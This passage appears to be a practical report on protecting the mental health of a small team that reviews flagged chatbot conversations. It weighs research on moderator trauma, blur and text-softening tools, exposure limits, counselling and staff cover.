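*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement on what to measure. The evidence indicates that moderation seriously harms some people, but it doesn't allow a precise estimate of how many. If each of three reviewers has a 5% chance of PTSD, there is a 14% chance that at least one has it. At 26% each, the chance is about 60%. Even at the lower figure, a small team should plan for the possibility that a reviewer will have PTSD.

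### Whether more exposure does more harm

Spence and colleagues found that distress rose with exposure, but Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the daily hours people spent on distressing material. They argue that the risk depends on working conditions and how people cope, as well as on the amount of exposure.

However, their calculation compared people whose intrusive memories were equally distressing. If longer hours make those memories more distressing, and that distress leads to PTSD, the comparison leaves out part of the effect of long hours. The result is therefore a weak reason to reject limits on exposure.

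Moderators in the study's international group spent an average of 3.0 hours a day on potentially distressing material, and those in Seattle spent 4.7 hours. The chat reviewer in the example takes just under five minutes per conversation, so she spends about 80 minutes a day on real problems and almost four hours on false flags, some of which are just as unpleasant.

Harm may also accumulate over the years. In *Awe versus Aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented, text-only social media posts. Those who had moderated for longer had a more negative experience. A small team has reason to take this finding seriously, because the same three people may read flagged conversations for years.

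Having to make decisions doesn't seem to add to the harm. In one of the three experiments in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026), people who only looked at disturbing images felt worse afterwards than people who also had to judge them. If the same is true of chats, letting a model make the decision won't protect a reviewer who still has to read the conversation.

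### When the material is private text

Reviewers can stop reading a disturbing passage partway through, whereas an image can shock them before they have time to look away. But they have to picture the scene in a text themselves. Among the international moderators who had experienced or witnessed trauma, those who tended to think in mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms. Reviewers with a vivid imagination might therefore find text harder than their colleagues do.

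The best-known account of harm from text concerns workers in Kenya who labelled passages for OpenAI. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* summarises TIME's 2023 investigation. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama, some graphically describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. About 36 workers each had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Many reportedly earned less than $2 an hour. The labels helped train a detector to keep such text from other people.

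All four workers who spoke to TIME said the work had "mentally scarred" them, and one had recurring visions. Their accounts are good evidence that text alone can cause lasting distress, though four people out of 36 are too few to show how common the harm was, and the low pay and fast pace may have made it worse. The text doesn't have to be extreme. Steiger and colleagues mention people who had nightmares after intensively labelling ordinary news articles.

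In the *HateBuffer* study, 80 people in South Korea each judged 100 online comments, half of them hateful. Researchers scored their mood from −24 to +24 by subtracting negative feelings from positive ones. Among those who saw the comments unaltered, the average score fell from 12 to 2 after about 18 minutes of reading. Nobody in the study read only harmless comments, so boredom may explain part of the fall.

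Private chats differ from both hateful comments and labelled passages. A comment is usually short and meant for strangers, whereas a chatbot user may write for weeks about things he has told nobody else. The former reader in the Pulitzer Center story compared the work to reading people's diaries. Merging a user's flags into one case helps a reviewer understand him, but she may also come to care more about him and be more distressed if he dies.

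Emergency dispatchers may be a closer comparison for chat reviewers than moderators are, because dispatchers deal with people in danger whom they can't see. Steiger and colleagues report that many dispatchers have been distressed during or just after at least one call. But dispatchers can talk to the caller and send an ambulance, whereas a chat reviewer may have no way to reach the user.

No study seems to have measured the mental health of people who review chatbot conversations. Gauthier and colleagues expect similar risks for people who test AI systems by provoking them into harmful answers, but did not study them.

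### Greyscale and blur

The main protective tools change how images look. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested greyscale and blurring with Google's moderators, who saw unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 moderators who got greyscale images felt more positive afterwards, while the 37 who got blurred images felt less positive, and some found the blur irritating. Neither change reduced negative feelings. Because everyone saw the unaltered images first, the greyscale group may have felt better partly because they expected to.

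Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested whether blur works better when people can control it in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*. They had online workers label images as sexual, graphic or safe, using one of six screens. Some screens had a fixed blur. Others let workers adjust the blur with a slider, click to clear a small area permanently, or hover the mouse over an area to clear it temporarily. Afterwards, the workers said whether such a job would leave them emotionally drained.

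| Screen | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The strong fixed blur protected people emotionally but made them much less accurate. The hover version protected them about as well without reducing accuracy or speed. Clicking was the most tiring, perhaps because people had to do so much of it. The small differences in accuracy among the three adjustable screens could be due to chance.

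This is good evidence for the hover design as a screen, but weak evidence that it protects anyone's health. Each person judged only nine images and imagined how a whole job would feel. The six groups also did not differ significantly in their overall balance of positive and negative feelings.

Newer research is less encouraging. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, cite work in which blur and greyscale did not reduce harm in a simulated moderation task. In one experiment, 309 people saw unaltered, greyscale or blurred images, and the three groups had similar anxiety, mood and intrusive memories afterwards. In another, 365 people chose their own format, and only 30% chose an altered one. Most of that 30% believed it had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's. People who saw blurred images tried hard to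 imagine the missing details. The blur was fixed, so these experiments don't rule out a benefit from the hover design.

McDonough and colleagues tested a technique that guides for journalists recommend, imagining a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. They had 202 people judge 32 images. About half of the people used the technique, and it made no measurable difference. A team should not offer it to reviewers as protection.

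Greyscale can work for images because colour is often irrelevant to the decision. A moderator can still recognise a dead body in black and white. Text disturbs reviewers through its meaning, which they also have to judge. ROOST lists greyscale images, muted videos and adjustable blur among the wellness features of its free review program, Coop. A chatbot team should turn these on for files that users upload, but they don't make the text of a conversation less disturbing.

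### Protection from text

*HateBuffer* tested screens that hid the group under attack in hateful comments, softened the wording, or did both. People who used these screens rated the comments as less severe, and 75% of those who saw only the softened wording felt it had protected them. But mood fell and fatigue rose about as much with the altered comments as with the unaltered ones. Everyone finished in under 50 minutes, so the study can't show whether softened wording helps over months.

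Other protections for text are easy to imagine, but nobody seems to have tested them on chat reviewers. The table lists the closest evidence.

| Protection | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| A warning before the conversation opens | Warning screens on Instagram raised anxiety beforehand and did not soften the impact |
| Milder wording, with the original on request | No gain in mood or fatigue in *HateBuffer* |
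| Folding away the most graphic passages | Studies of blur, which concern images |
| A summary before the transcript | None on wellbeing |
| Grouping cases so that nothing comes as a surprise | None |

Lubag (2024) describes the study behind the Instagram result in *Instagram's content warning screens may increase anxiety, study finds*. The result is a reason not to put a dramatic warning on every case. A plain label such as "abuse, past, 40 messages" may be better because it helps the reviewer decide when to open the case. If the deadline allows, she can then avoid reading the day's worst conversation just before she goes home.

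Folding seems the most promising untested option. A user who describes childhood abuse may include details that have no bearing on whether he is in danger now. The software could fold those messages under a one-line description and let the reviewer open them if necessary. It should leave plans, methods, times and places visible because they show how urgent a case is. A summary could also prepare the reviewer for disturbing content, but it can omit the line that decides the case, so she should still read the conversation.

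### What hiding text can cost

Protection can make reviewers slower. In the *HateBuffer* study, people took about 18 minutes to judge 100 unaltered comments, but 25 minutes (39% longer) when the wording was softened and they could press a button to see the original.

If chat reviewers slowed down by the same percentage, the team in the example would manage about 180 readings a day instead of 250, too few to cover its 190 flags even if it stopped sampling unflagged conversations. But the delay may depend more on the number of items than on their length. The slower group took about four extra seconds per comment, which over 250 conversations would add only about 18 minutes a day for the whole team. A trial of a week or two would show which estimate is closer.

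Hiding text can also cause mistakes. Average accuracy was similar across the *HateBuffer* groups, at 75% to 80%. But participants who couldn't see whom a comment attacked caught 54% of the hateful comments, compared with 62% for those who saw everything. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 19 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a serious drop in detection.

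The softened versions worked slightly better for catching hateful comments, but the researchers had chosen the milder wording by hand from a model's suggestions. A chatbot team would have to rely on a model alone. If it changed "I'm going to hang myself tonight" to "I'm feeling very low tonight", the reviewer would not see the method or the intention. Folding text away is therefore safer than rewriting it, because the reviewer can see that something is missing.

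A team should test folded text on closed cases before using it in the live queue, as it does with shortened views. Reviewers should also be able to turn folding off, since some may find having to keep opening passages more tiring than reading them.

### Limits, breaks and control over the work

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting daily exposure. No trial seems to have tested a limit on moderators, so nobody knows how many hours are safe. The main evidence for a limit is Spence and colleagues' finding that distress rises with exposure. A limit is still a sensible precaution, because little work is lost if reviewers have other useful tasks to do.

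Having breaks may matter more than what people do in them. The moderators in *Awe versus Aww* saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks, and this did not make them feel better. McDonough and colleagues report that the pictures even increased their distress. However, *HateBuffer* cites a study in which pleasant videos did reduce negative feelings among people who labelled videos of car accidents. A team can let reviewers decide how to spend their breaks, as long as they can get away from the screen.

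Reviewers' control over their work probably matters too. Steiger and colleagues draw on a model of work stress in which high demands do the most damage when people have little control over how they meet them. Some moderators have fixed quotas and can't leave their desks when they want to. A chatbot team can avoid this by letting reviewers pause after a hard case and choose the order of cases with similar deadlines.

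Moderators quoted by Steiger and colleagues found constant accuracy measurement as stressful as a quota. A small team still needs second readings and a few gold items, but it can use the results to improve its rules rather than rank its reviewers. It should also avoid using graphic conversations as gold items when milder ones would test the same rule.

Reviewers should be able to avoid certain topics. Someone whose brother killed himself may be able to read about fraud and violence but not about suicide. With three reviewers, this works if at least two can take every topic. This is harder at weekends, when only one person is on call, so the team needs to agree in advance who that person can phone.

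### Colleagues and counsellors

International moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. They may have suffered because they kept the work to themselves, or told fewer people because they already felt unwell. Talking about the work is particularly difficult for chat reviewers because they have promised to keep users' conversations private. The team should tell them what they may say at home, for example that they read about a suicide today, without details that could identify the user.

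Reviewers can discuss cases freely only with colleagues. A short talk after a disturbing case lets them do so and may also reveal a mistake. It should be voluntary, and colleagues don't need to hear the graphic details. There seems to be no trial of such talks among moderators, but in Gauthier et al.'s survey, moderators who felt more connected to other people had fewer symptoms.

The evidence for professional counselling is better, though it comes from other workplaces. Steiger and colleagues cite a review of workplace counselling in which 80% of employees were satisfied and symptoms generally improved. They also cite evidence that programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, help more than distraction. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that negative thoughts and avoidance predicted worse symptoms three months later.

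There is less evidence that general resilience training helps. McDonough and colleagues describe a three-month programme for moderators, after which burnout and secondary trauma were about the same as before and resilience was slightly lower. There was no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell whether the moderators would have fared worse without the programme.

Counsellors need to be independent of the employer. Steiger and colleagues mention news reports that companies had pressed counsellors to reveal what moderators told them. In Kenya, Sama said its workers could see therapists individually or in groups at any time, but workers who spoke to TIME said they could get only group sessions. A small operator can avoid both problems by paying for an outside therapist whom reviewers book themselves, and asking for invoices that don't name the reviewers.

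An independent counsellor is also better placed than the founder to check on reviewers' health. A questionnaire can't be anonymous in a team of three, and few people will tick "thoughts of self-harm" on a form their boss will read. The founder can still notice outward signs, such as a reviewer taking more sick days or always leaving the urgent queue to others.

In 2020, Facebook settled for $52 million with moderators who had developed PTSD at work. Das and colleagues note that the company had given moderators controls to blur images and mute sound the year before. The settlement is evidence that neglecting reviewers' wellbeing is a financial risk for employers, but it does not show which protections work.

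### When nobody can take over

Large companies can move people off disturbing material for a while because others can replace them. A team of three can rotate too, but the other two then have to read more. If the team splits its filtered queue as described earlier, with 40 urgent flags a day including weekends, it has 56 to read each working day, which takes about four and a half hours. Three reviewers would each spend an hour and a half a day. If one takes a week off the urgent queue, the other two would each spend two and a quarter hours a day.

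A daily limit on urgent cases can leave the team short when a reviewer is absent. If nobody may spend more than two hours a day on these cases, three reviewers have six hours, and the day's 56 cases take only four and a half. When one reviewer is ill or on holiday, the other two have four hours and can read 50 of the cases. A substitute would need about half an hour to read the remaining six.

The team should therefore train a fourth person before it needs one. This could be the founder, someone from customer support or a former reviewer. The substitute might read urgent cases for an hour every other week to stay in practice, with a colleague checking the decisions. If the team can't find anyone, it and another small operator could cover for each other, but they would need a contract that protects users' privacy and would have to tell users that outsiders may read their conversations.

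Without a substitute, the team has to reduce the work. It can leave low-risk flags for later, sample fewer unflagged conversations, or let a model decide petty fraud cases if a trial has shown it does this well. Raising the threshold for suicide or violence would also shorten the queue and protect reviewers, but they would miss some of the users who most need them. Turning off the chatbot for a weekend may be better than having one exhausted person on call for the third week in a row.

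After a very disturbing case, a reviewer should be able to stop for the day without asking permission. If she stops at noon, she leaves about 30 flags unread, most of them not urgent. Her colleagues can review the urgent ones that afternoon and spread the rest over the next few days.

Reviewers also need to be able to stop reviewing without losing their income. When Sama ended its contract with OpenAI early, some workers moved to lower-paid contracts and others lost their jobs. A reviewer who expects the same outcome has a strong reason to hide her symptoms. In a small company, she could spend a few months maintaining the detector or answering support mail at the same pay. The founder should promise this when hiring her, and have her read a few typical conversations before she accepts the job.
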